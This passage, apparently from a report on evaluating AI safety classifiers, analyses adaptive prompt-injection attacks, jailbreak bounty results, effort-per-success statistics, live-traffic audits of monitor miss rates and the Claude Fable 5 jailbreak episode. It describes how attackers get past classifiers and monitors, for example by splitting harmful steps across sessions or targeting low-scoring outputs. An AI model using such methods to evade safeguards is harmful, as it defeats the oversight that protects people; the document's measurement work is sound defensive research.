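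### Static and adaptive tests of the same defences

A static attack set can also be too easy. Its attacks are not adapted to the classifier under test, so their success rate is usually a loose lower bound on the worst-case risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

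*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in material that an AI agent retrieves. The tests used two small models. The static attacks were run on 420 cases. The six adaptive attacks, which revised their text in response to the defended agent's behaviour, were run on only 40 because they took far more resources to run. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The gap was 20.1 percentage points on that model and 11.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, for an average of 15.8.

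These gaps probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The team chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable to a static attack on them. Taking the highest of six measured rates also biases the result upward, especially in a small sample. If all six attacks had a true success rate of 30% and independent results, the highest measured rate would average about 39% with 40 cases and about 33% with 420. Attacks on the same cases tend to succeed together, which reduces this bias.

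He and colleagues also report averages over all attacks of each kind, which avoid the second problem. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen retrieved text, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. RETA, the team's own method, trains the agent to check its actions against the user's task.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
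|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The top row helps account for the choice of cases, because every defence in a column faced the same ones. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard prevented nine tenths of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded about as often with it as with no defence. The use of vulnerable cases alone is unlikely to explain this difference, though running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have settled the question. MetaSecAlign kept more of its benefit against adaptive attacks, so adaptation does not weaken every defence equally.

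RETA's low attack success rates are still only lower bounds on its worst-case rate, because a seventh attack might do better than the six tested. The most successful of the six beat it in 3 of 40 cases on Qwen3-4B, and the exact 95% interval for that attack alone is 1.6% to 20.4%. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on attacks generated by one automated method. Success rates fell for the kinds of attack in the training data, but for one unseen kind the rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

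Static testing remains common. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method cut the success rate of prompt injections against one model from 39.5% to 1.0%, but states that it considers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model. PIGuard's results show that such a figure can imply little about attackers who adapt.

### Do the test attackers have too much access and compute?

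A developer may object that her users never see the classifier's weights or scores, can't run thousands of automated attempts, and may lose their accounts if they try. An attack success rate measured without those limits would then be weak evidence of how often her users could succeed.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, because otherwise a test may measure the weakness of the attacker instead of the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences, as in cryptography, are secure only because breaking them takes too much computation. But they argue that a defence isn't secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day.

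Adaptive attacks don't always require access to a system's internals, which weakens the objection about access. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access, and at the lowest the attacker sees only the system's final output. All six of the adaptive attacks that He and colleagues ran observed only the agent's behaviour. Automated attacks can also be weaker than real ones, since skilled people often still succeed when programs don't.

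The objection about compute is sound if the developer wants to forecast the deployed miss rate. If an attack succeeds on 90% of requests after 10,000 attempts each, the worst-case risk is at least 90% under rules that permit 10,000 attempts, but ordinary users' harmful outputs won't necessarily get through at that rate. The developer can address both concerns by fixing the attacker's access and number of attempts in advance, as Biggio and colleagues recommend, and repeating the test at several levels. If the success rate is 2% after 10 attempts per request and 90% after 10,000, a limit on attempts may protect the service from most people, but only if no one can reuse a successful attack in a single attempt.

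## Measuring how much effort it takes to defeat a classifier

A developer can measure how much effort each successful attack takes, in hours of work, queries or money, instead of fixing the number of attempts and measuring how often an attack succeeds. The difference between a classifier that takes ten minutes to defeat and one that takes a thousand hours matters a great deal, even if both would eventually fail against a determined attacker.

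### Successes per hour

If a group of attackers spends H hours in total and succeeds k times, the estimated rate is k/H successes per hour, or one success every H/k hours. If successes occur independently and at a constant rate, k follows a Poisson distribution, and the relative precision of the estimate depends only on k. With 400 successes, the 95% interval extends about 10% on either side of the estimate. With four, it runs from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times the estimate. The same formulas work when effort is measured in queries or dollars instead of hours.

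The total H has to include the hours of everyone who failed. Suppose that 100 people each try for up to 20 hours, and that a success takes 500 hours of work on average. About four people will succeed, averaging about 10 hours each because nobody works for more than 20. A developer who reports that average will underestimate the effort by a factor of 50. If she instead divides the total of nearly 2,000 hours by four, she gets the correct figure of about 500.

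Predicting the number of successes after release also requires an estimate of how much effort people will put in. If a success takes 500 hours on average, someone who spends five hours has about a 1% chance, so 1,000 such people would succeed about ten times. This forecast holds only if the public is about as skilled as the attackers in the test.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied both kinds of measure to the same classifiers. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built an output filter for a language model that wrote stories. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the classifier blocked the proposal if it seemed to introduce an injury to a character. The model then proposed new sentences until one passed. Injuries stood in for outputs that would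 be catastrophic in a real system, and the team chose them because people without special training can recognise them.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on labelled story excerpts. They then used adversarial training, which meant collecting examples that defeated the classifier, adding them to the training data, and repeating this with further kinds of attack. For the held-out test, they drew 100,033 new excerpts at random, of which 2,447 contained an injury. They also paid contractors to attack the classifiers and recorded the time per successful attack. The attack times below come from the final version of their paper, with 95% intervals in brackets.

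| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the held-out test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Injuries in the filtered output | 0.003% (0 to 0.007%) | 0.002% (0 to 0.006%) |
| Minutes per successful attack, with software tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without tools | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

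Without any filter, about 2.4% of the model's sentences introduced an injury. The team could accept blocking a quarter of harmless sentences because the model wrote another one each time, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be too restrictive to be useful.

The rate of injuries in the filtered output needs a correction. Some story openings lead mostly to sentences that the classifier blocks, but the system keeps trying until one passes, so these openings contribute as many final sentences as any other. Ziegler and colleagues weighted each opening by the inverse of its acceptance rate, which they estimated from 100 proposed sentences. An opening where one sentence in ten passes counts ten times as much as one where every sentence passes. They warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, because the sample may have missed a few rare failures with large weights.

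The fall from 0.003% to 0.002% is not evidence of improvement. Each classifier missed two excerpts, one of them in common, and the estimates differ because the other misses had different weights. The labels were also uncertain at error rates this low. The four classifiers the team trained missed only four different excerpts between them, and the researchers considered just one clearly harmful.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate from 0.08% this way, the team would have needed a separate sample of about 58,000 injurious excerpts for each classifier. Finding that many would have meant labelling about 2.4 million random excerpts per classifier. The attack test was more precise because the contractors produced failures on purpose. They wrote 1,584 attacks against the four classifiers, and labellers judged 84% of these injurious, which gives hundreds of successful attacks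 per classifier.

Sample size is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers loosened the thresholds so that every classifier missed more, the held-out results were about the same for all four. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made failures harder to find deliberately while leaving the expected risk roughly unchanged. The held-out estimate may have been correct both times, but it couldn't show that the attackers' work had doubled.

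### Whose effort, and for what kind of success?

Ziegler and colleagues propose measuring how hard it is to find a new failure when the failure rate is too low to measure. In their own work, this difficulty depended heavily on the attacker. In an early, informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the software tools but only one in 3.5 hours without them, a tenfold difference. In the larger experiment, the tools made contractors only 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

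Successful attacks also differed in severity. One researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier for severity, without knowing which classifier they had defeated, and found that attacks on the more heavily trained classifiers involved somewhat milder injuries. The doubling in time per success may therefore understate how much the training helped against severe failures.

Redwood Research soon became less optimistic. Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, describes a blatant failure of the trained classifier that a team member found in about 40 minutes. The contractors had instructions to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the attacks in its training data. If so, the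 increase from 13 to 26 minutes applies only to attackers who use the methods in that data, and an attacker with a different method might need no extra time.

### The prototype and the later Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used paid attackers to test classifiers meant for real products. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes two systems, each with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The two systems went through different tests:

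| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | 183 active red-teamers for an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 held-out automated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attempts blocked |
| Cost in refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |

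The red-teamers spent the thousands of hours in the left column attacking a system that was far too strict to release. The 0.38 points in the right column come from a later system that they did not attack, so combining the two figures would be a mistake.

The prototype's red-teamers had to find a single approach that would get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it had at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. The red-teamers submitted 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues kept 85 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. None of these had answers to all ten questions, although nine had answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five. The number of successful reports per question ranged from four for the hardest to over 30 for the easiest.

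The team estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a red-teamer as working throughout any block that contained a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The 90% interval for the total is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the real figure may be even lower if participants exaggerated their hours.

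For the later system, Sharma and colleagues generated jailbreak attempts automatically by combining known techniques and text transformations. The held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only components absent from the process that generated the training data. Some of these components were entirely new, and others had been designed to get past classifiers in general. Without classifiers, the model blocked only 14% of these attempts.

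This is a demanding held-out test, but the attempts were fixed in advance and covered only ten questions. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 95% figure would be about 0.6 percentage points. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect described earlier makes the set equivalent to about 100 independent attempts, and the margin grows to about 4 points.

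The team also set the two classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% is probably slightly too favourable because of selection bias. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

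Sharma and colleagues built a version of the later system covering the same subject as the prototype and tested it on a sample of the red-teamers' old prompts. It let through fewer attacks than the prototype and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They acknowledge this comparison may not be representative because the red-teamers had adapted to the prototype.

### Five days without a success

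In a week-long demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. There were eight levels, each with one question. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

If passes had been equally likely at any time during the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. A constant rate therefore describes this contest poorly. People had to work through the levels in order, they presumably learned as they went, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day.

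If the test had stopped after five days, it would have recorded no successes. Participants spent about 3,700 hours over the week, so if they spread these evenly, about 2,640 had passed by then. By the rule of three, zero successes in 2,640 hours gives a 95% upper bound of one success per 880 hours. At that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours would have produced at most 1.2 successes on average, but there were four.

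The total number of hours also depends on which people are counted. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent 3,700 hours on the demonstration, while all 13,960 people who tried it spent an estimated total of more than 10,000 hours. Either figure could be used as the effort needed to find the single universal jailbreak, and neither is obviously right. Counting only people who passed a level excludes casual visitors, but it also excludes anyone who tried hard and failed at the first question.

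The universal jailbreak doesn't prove that this system was weaker than the prototype, either. If both systems had the same true success rate per hour, a single success would occur during the demonstration's 3,700 hours, rather than the prototype's 4,720, about 44% of the time.

### Four discovery rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The oldest again had separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. The next replaced these with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. The third, a two-stage system, saved computation by using a lightweight exchange classifier to decide which exchanges a better one should examine. In the production system, the first stage is a linear probe on the language model's internal activations, and the final score combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier.

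The team tested some of these components on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by red-teamers whose work had never been used as training data. However, they chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers by minimising the attack success rate on the test set itself. The resulting bias is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones for the probe and the small external classifier. The exchanges were also a static attack set, collected before the new classifiers existed.

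To measure refusals, the team ran the production system on a month of live traffic in "shadow" mode, where it scored exchanges without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them. This figure does not show how many flags were mistakes or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

For robustness, the main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The last two columns of the table convert their counts to rates per million queries and add exact 95% Poisson intervals:

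| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system's estimated rate is less than a third of the oldest design's, but their intervals overlap from 10.0 to 28.1. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If the two systems had the same true rate, the 14 discoveries would split at least this favourably to the production system about 15% of the time. If the production system's estimated rate had held over 695,000 queries, giving three or four discoveries, that probability would have been only 1% to 2%.

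The evidence that reading whole exchanges helps is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in a combined 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest design, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time.

All these calculations treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of related queries and report several similar attacks, so the true intervals are probably wider. The query count also depends on the classifier under test. Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more users qualify, and its discovery rate per query may look lower.

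Conditions also changed between the campaigns. For the two-stage and production systems, red-teamers no longer spent credits on queries, which may have lowered the measured rate by leading them to send more queries per idea. They also received sample questions with grading criteria, which should have made them more effective. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It is unclear whether these changes together raised or lowered the rate.

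An estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production system produced one high-risk vulnerability. The 95% interval for the discovery rate is one per 69,000 hours to one per 310 hours. The person who found the vulnerability reported spending 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but a minimum tends to be shorter when there are more discoveries. If discovery times for two systems follow the same exponential distribution, the fastest of 13 discoveries takes on average one thirteenth as long as a single discovery. The 30 hours are therefore weak evidence that the production system takes longer to defeat.

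### What "none found" supports

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that no participant in the production system's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions. With zero successes in 1,736 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 580 hours. For the 2025 prototype, with zero in 4,720 hours, the bound is one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 if the true number of hours was at the low end of its interval. Even a rate of one per 1,600 hours would allow six universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours of similar work.

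These bounds apply to people like the participants, working under the same conditions. For example, the bounty programme for the two-stage system also produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Skill is unevenly distributed, so the number of people may matter more than the number of hours. If none of the prototype's 183 active red-teamers could find a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who could is 1.6%. If one person in 200 has the necessary skill, a random group of 183 would include no such person 40% of the time, and more hours from the others might not help. Sharma and colleagues did select for ability. They had a language model score applicants' answers for effort,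 skill and ethics, and most of those they invited had experience of jailbreaking. Selecting for ethics makes sense in a bounty programme, but it presumably excludes some of the people the classifier is meant to stop.

The incentives were modest for such specialised work. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype's programme, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. Over 4,720 hours, the bounties come to about $20 an hour, and no individual was guaranteed payment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned their reward once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more than the bounty, also has little reason to report it.

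In other respects the tests made the attackers' task easier than it would be in real use. In the prototype's programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could usually revise a report once. In the public demonstration, an automated grader assessed each attempt. Somebody trying to make a weapon has no such grader, and Sharma and colleagues note that the only way to check an answer would be to follow its instructions. A real non-expert could therefore need far more hours per success than participants did in the tests.

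A developer's rule for when to stop testing also affects what a null result means. Suppose she tests each version for 1,000 hours, revises it if any attack succeeds, and releases the first version that withstands every attack. If her revisions achieve nothing and every version has a true rate of one successful attack per 1,000 hours, 37% of versions will still pass by luck, and she will have one to release after fewer than three rounds on average. This is selection bias again, and the remedy is to test the chosen version again for a length of time she fixes in advance.

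The measured effort also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, arguing that an attack that worked on a subset of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. If someone needs detailed answers at ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Willison's objection is stronger for someone who needs help with just one or two steps, or who can try a different jailbreak at each. The developer can address both concerns by reporting how many questions each attack got answered, as the 2025 paper does.

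### The first success and the next ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models by attacking them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, though the effort needed varied greatly. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to defeat one system and over seven hours to defeat another released six months later.

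That is an increase of about 40 times, but it comes from one success on each system. If successes on each system occur at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two times also measure different kinds of work, because the expert defeated the earlier system with a method that was already public but had to invent one for the later system. AISI also found much less progress outside biological misuse, so a time measured for one kind of request should not be applied to others. Times also differ between companies. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

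The 10-minute result shows that an attack may take little effort to reuse once somebody has published it. An estimate of 1,700 hours per success covers only the work of finding a new attack.

How quickly the developer blocks a published method can matter as much as the hours per success. Anthropic kept its classifiers unchanged throughout the public demonstration, but Sharma and colleagues write that in real use they could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the system. Suppose that attackers together spend 1,000 hours a week, need 1,700 hours to find each new universal jailbreak, and publish each one they find. If the developer takes two weeks to fix each jailbreak, and attackers start searching for the next only after the fix, a working jailbreak will be available about 54% of the time. If the fix takes one day, this falls to about 8%, although each jailbreak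 still takes 1,700 hours to find.

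## Estimating the miss rate on live traffic after deployment

Once a classifier is in use, the developer can sample real traffic instead of guessing what people will send. Last month's outputs came from D(f), the distribution her classifier helped create, so a random sample of them satisfies premise 1 for that month. If reviewers label the sample correctly, she can use it to estimate the deployed miss rate, which reflects how attackers responded to the classifier.

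Whoever estimates the miss rate on live traffic has to store the traffic long enough for someone to read it, which not every service allows. OpenAI, for example, offers "zero data retention" on some of its services. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class. Anthropic said this was to defend against new attacks, including ones spread over many requests, and to find false alarms.

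### Reviewing only the flagged outputs

Suppose the classifier screens 1,000,000 outputs in a month and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find that 900 are harmful, so the classifier's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 90%. The other 100 are false alarms. Only flagged outputs can be false alarms, so the reviewers have seen all of them, and the false alarm rate is about 0.01%.

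The review gives no information about misses, because a miss is a harmful output that the classifier didn't flag. The 900 could be nearly all of the month's harmful outputs or a tenth of them. The review therefore can't be used to estimate recall, the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate.

User reports and bug bounties will reveal some misses, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to report. The developer therefore can't calculate a miss rate from the number of reports.

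### Auditing a random sample of the rest

To estimate the misses, she has reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs. They find two harmful ones. Each output in the sample stands for 99.9 unflagged outputs, so the estimate is about 200 misses, and the miss rate is

200/(200 + 900) = 18%.

The held-out estimate was 0.5%. The audit is a much better guide to that month, but it is imprecise because it depends on only two outputs. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 10,000 corresponds to 24 to 722 misses, or a miss rate of 3% to 45%. The estimated number of misses is unbiased, but the miss rate calculated from it is slightly too low on average. If the true number of misses were 200, repeated audits of this size would give an average miss rate of about 17%.

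Reviewing more outputs improves the estimate slowly. A reviewer would have to read about a third of the month's traffic to estimate the number of misses to within about 20%. Companies prefer to review flagged outputs because a thousand of them contain 900 harmful ones, while a thousand unflagged outputs contain an average of 0.2.

The number of misses is useful to report alongside the miss rate, because the rate also depends on how often people keep trying after they are blocked. If one person prompted 400 of the 900 blocked outputs, excluding that person would raise the miss rate to 29%, though the number of misses would still be 200.

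### Reading more of the high-scoring outputs

If the classifier's scores are informative, most misses will have scores not far below the threshold. The developer can have reviewers read more outputs in that range, then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each harmful output they find as 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to estimate the rate of rare harmful answers.

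Suppose that she splits the unflagged outputs into two groups by score and has reviewers read 5,000 from each:

| Unflagged outputs | Number | Read | Each one counts as | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 49,000 | 5,000 | 9.8 | 20 | 196 |
| Lower-scoring | 950,000 | 5,000 | 190 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is again 18%, but it is now based on 20 harmful outputs instead of two. If the lower-scoring group really contains no harmful outputs, the 95% interval narrows from 3–45% to 12–25%.

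That condition matters because, by the rule of three, finding nothing in 5,000 lower-scoring outputs still allows up to about 570 misses in that group, which would raise the miss rate to 46%. A simple random audit would have taken about 9,500 of its 10,000 outputs from the lower-scoring group, and finding no misses there would have reduced that upper limit to about 300. Weighted sampling therefore estimates misses near the threshold more precisely than a simple random audit does, but at the expense of precision for all other misses.

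Attackers can make this trade a bad one because they look for text that the classifier scores as harmless. Suppose they get 400 low-scoring harmful outputs past it, on top of the existing 200 misses, which raises the true miss rate to 40%. A simple random audit has about a 2% chance of including none of the 400. With 5,000 outputs from the lower-scoring group, the chance is 12%. If the developer reads only 1,000 from that group and 9,000 from the other, the chance of missing all 400 is about two thirds, and she will then probably report a miss rate close to 18%. If her reviewers find one, it counts as 950 misses, and the estimate jumps to about 56%. The estimated number of misses is still correct on average, but it will be wrong in almost every month.

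The classifier's own score is a poor guide to its blind spots, so it makes sense to select part of the sample using other signals, such as a second classifier trained on different data or an account's history. Account history is useful because someone who eventually succeeds has often had several attempts blocked first. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (the report on tests and safeguards published with the model) describes a similar approach to enforcement, in which accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Account history won't help with someone who copies a working jailbreak and succeeds on the first try.

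### Disguised harm and out-of-date audits

The audit assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. An attack that disguises the content well enough to get past the classifier may also get past a tired reviewer. If reviewers recognise only half of the misses, an audit estimate of 200 misses corresponds to about 400 actual misses, and the miss rate is 31% instead of 18%.

Reviewers can also mistake harmless outputs for harmful ones, which creates false misses, as it can in a held-out set. If they do this for one harmless output in 5,000, these mistakes alone would produce about two "misses" in the sample, enough to account for the entire estimate of 18%. An expert can correct this error by re-reading only two outputs, but would have to re-read the other 9,998 to find harm that the reviewers overlooked.

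Some harm isn't visible in any single output. The GPT-6 Astra card warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into a harmful whole. Reviewers who see one output at a time would correctly label every step harmless. An audit of whole accounts could detect the pattern if the steps all came from one account.

An audit also measures only past traffic. The prompt detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* became steadily worse over nine months even though nobody was trying to defeat it, and attackers make this happen faster. If the developer retrains the classifier on the misses she found, her 18% estimate won't apply to the new classifier or to the new traffic it will soon receive.

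More frequent audits would give more current but less precise estimates. Splitting the 10,000 reviews evenly over four weeks would leave an average of 0.5 missed harmful outputs in each week's sample. If a new jailbreak then quadrupled the misses in the last week, the expected number in that week's sample would rise to two, but there would still be a 14% chance that the sample contained none. A weekly audit this small can reveal a collapse in the classifier's performance, but it can't measure ordinary changes from week to week.

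### What developers report about their monitors

OpenAI has published recall and precision for the classifiers it calls monitors. They work in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a text is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and if it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether the text breaks the rules. Two of the company's system cards, for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), give these figures:

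| Model and subject | Classifier | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | Topic | Resembles production traffic, synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, expert labels | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Topic | Resembles production traffic, synthetic labels | Over 90% | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Reasoning monitor, prompts | Difficult cases, expert labels | 77.8% | 37.1% |
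| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Reasoning monitor, responses | Difficult cases, expert labels | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI measured the topic classifiers' recall on data that resemble live traffic, but this recall shows how well they recognise a subject, not harm. OpenAI also set each threshold to reach a minimum recall of 95% for biology and 90% for cybersecurity. If it measured recall on the same data it used to set the thresholds, the figures partly reflect those minimums.

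The reasoning monitors' figures do concern harm, but OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult by including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The miss rate of 11.2% on responses is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary harmful responses. It could still be far lower than the miss rate for attacks designed to defeat the current version. Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% would not give the recall of the whole biology system, because the two figures come from different data.

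The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the reasoning monitor, which was running with slightly earlier models. They found six that worked on all the test prompts, or one for every 229 hours. A recall of 77.8% or 88.8% is not enough to predict that rate.

Later cards are more explicit about what their test data represent. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a similar two-stage monitor without giving its recall, and warns that the cybersecurity tests of the model itself use difficult cases that don't represent production behaviour. The GPT-5.6 card has a similar warning about its own difficult benchmarks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a sample resembling real traffic to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. That is closer to what an audit needs, but it doesn't measure the monitor's performance.

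For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI evaluated the two stages together, which avoids the problem of combining separate figures. The test cases were a mixture of borderline or risky production traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in production. This mixture covers more kinds of harm than a random sample would, but OpenAI chose the proportions, so the overall recall does not estimate recall on live traffic.

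### The launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At the same time, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers checked both requests and outputs. When they detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

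The launch post reported that an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the post also reported that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly to find.

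Anthropic also said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to harmless users, not a false alarm rate.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a bypass almost immediately, publishing screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, he had gotten past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers.

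Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. The strength of this claim about live traffic depends on how the company chose what to review, which SecurityWeek's article doesn't explain. If it read 10,000 random unflagged outputs and found nothing, up to three in 10,000 unflagged outputs overall could still have been harmful. If it looked mainly at flagged conversations, it would have seen few of the harmful outputs that the safeguards missed.

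On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

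The government explained little of its reasoning in public. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive cited national security but gave no specific details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's objection that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

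The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. ITPro reports that Amazon first shared its findings with Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials. His concerns were reportedly about the most capable models in general, not Anthropic in particular.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stating that exports of the models no longer required a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested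 could write the same demonstration. By its account, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

These tests support Anthropic's claim that the particular outputs in the report were not very dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained, which may have worried the government more.

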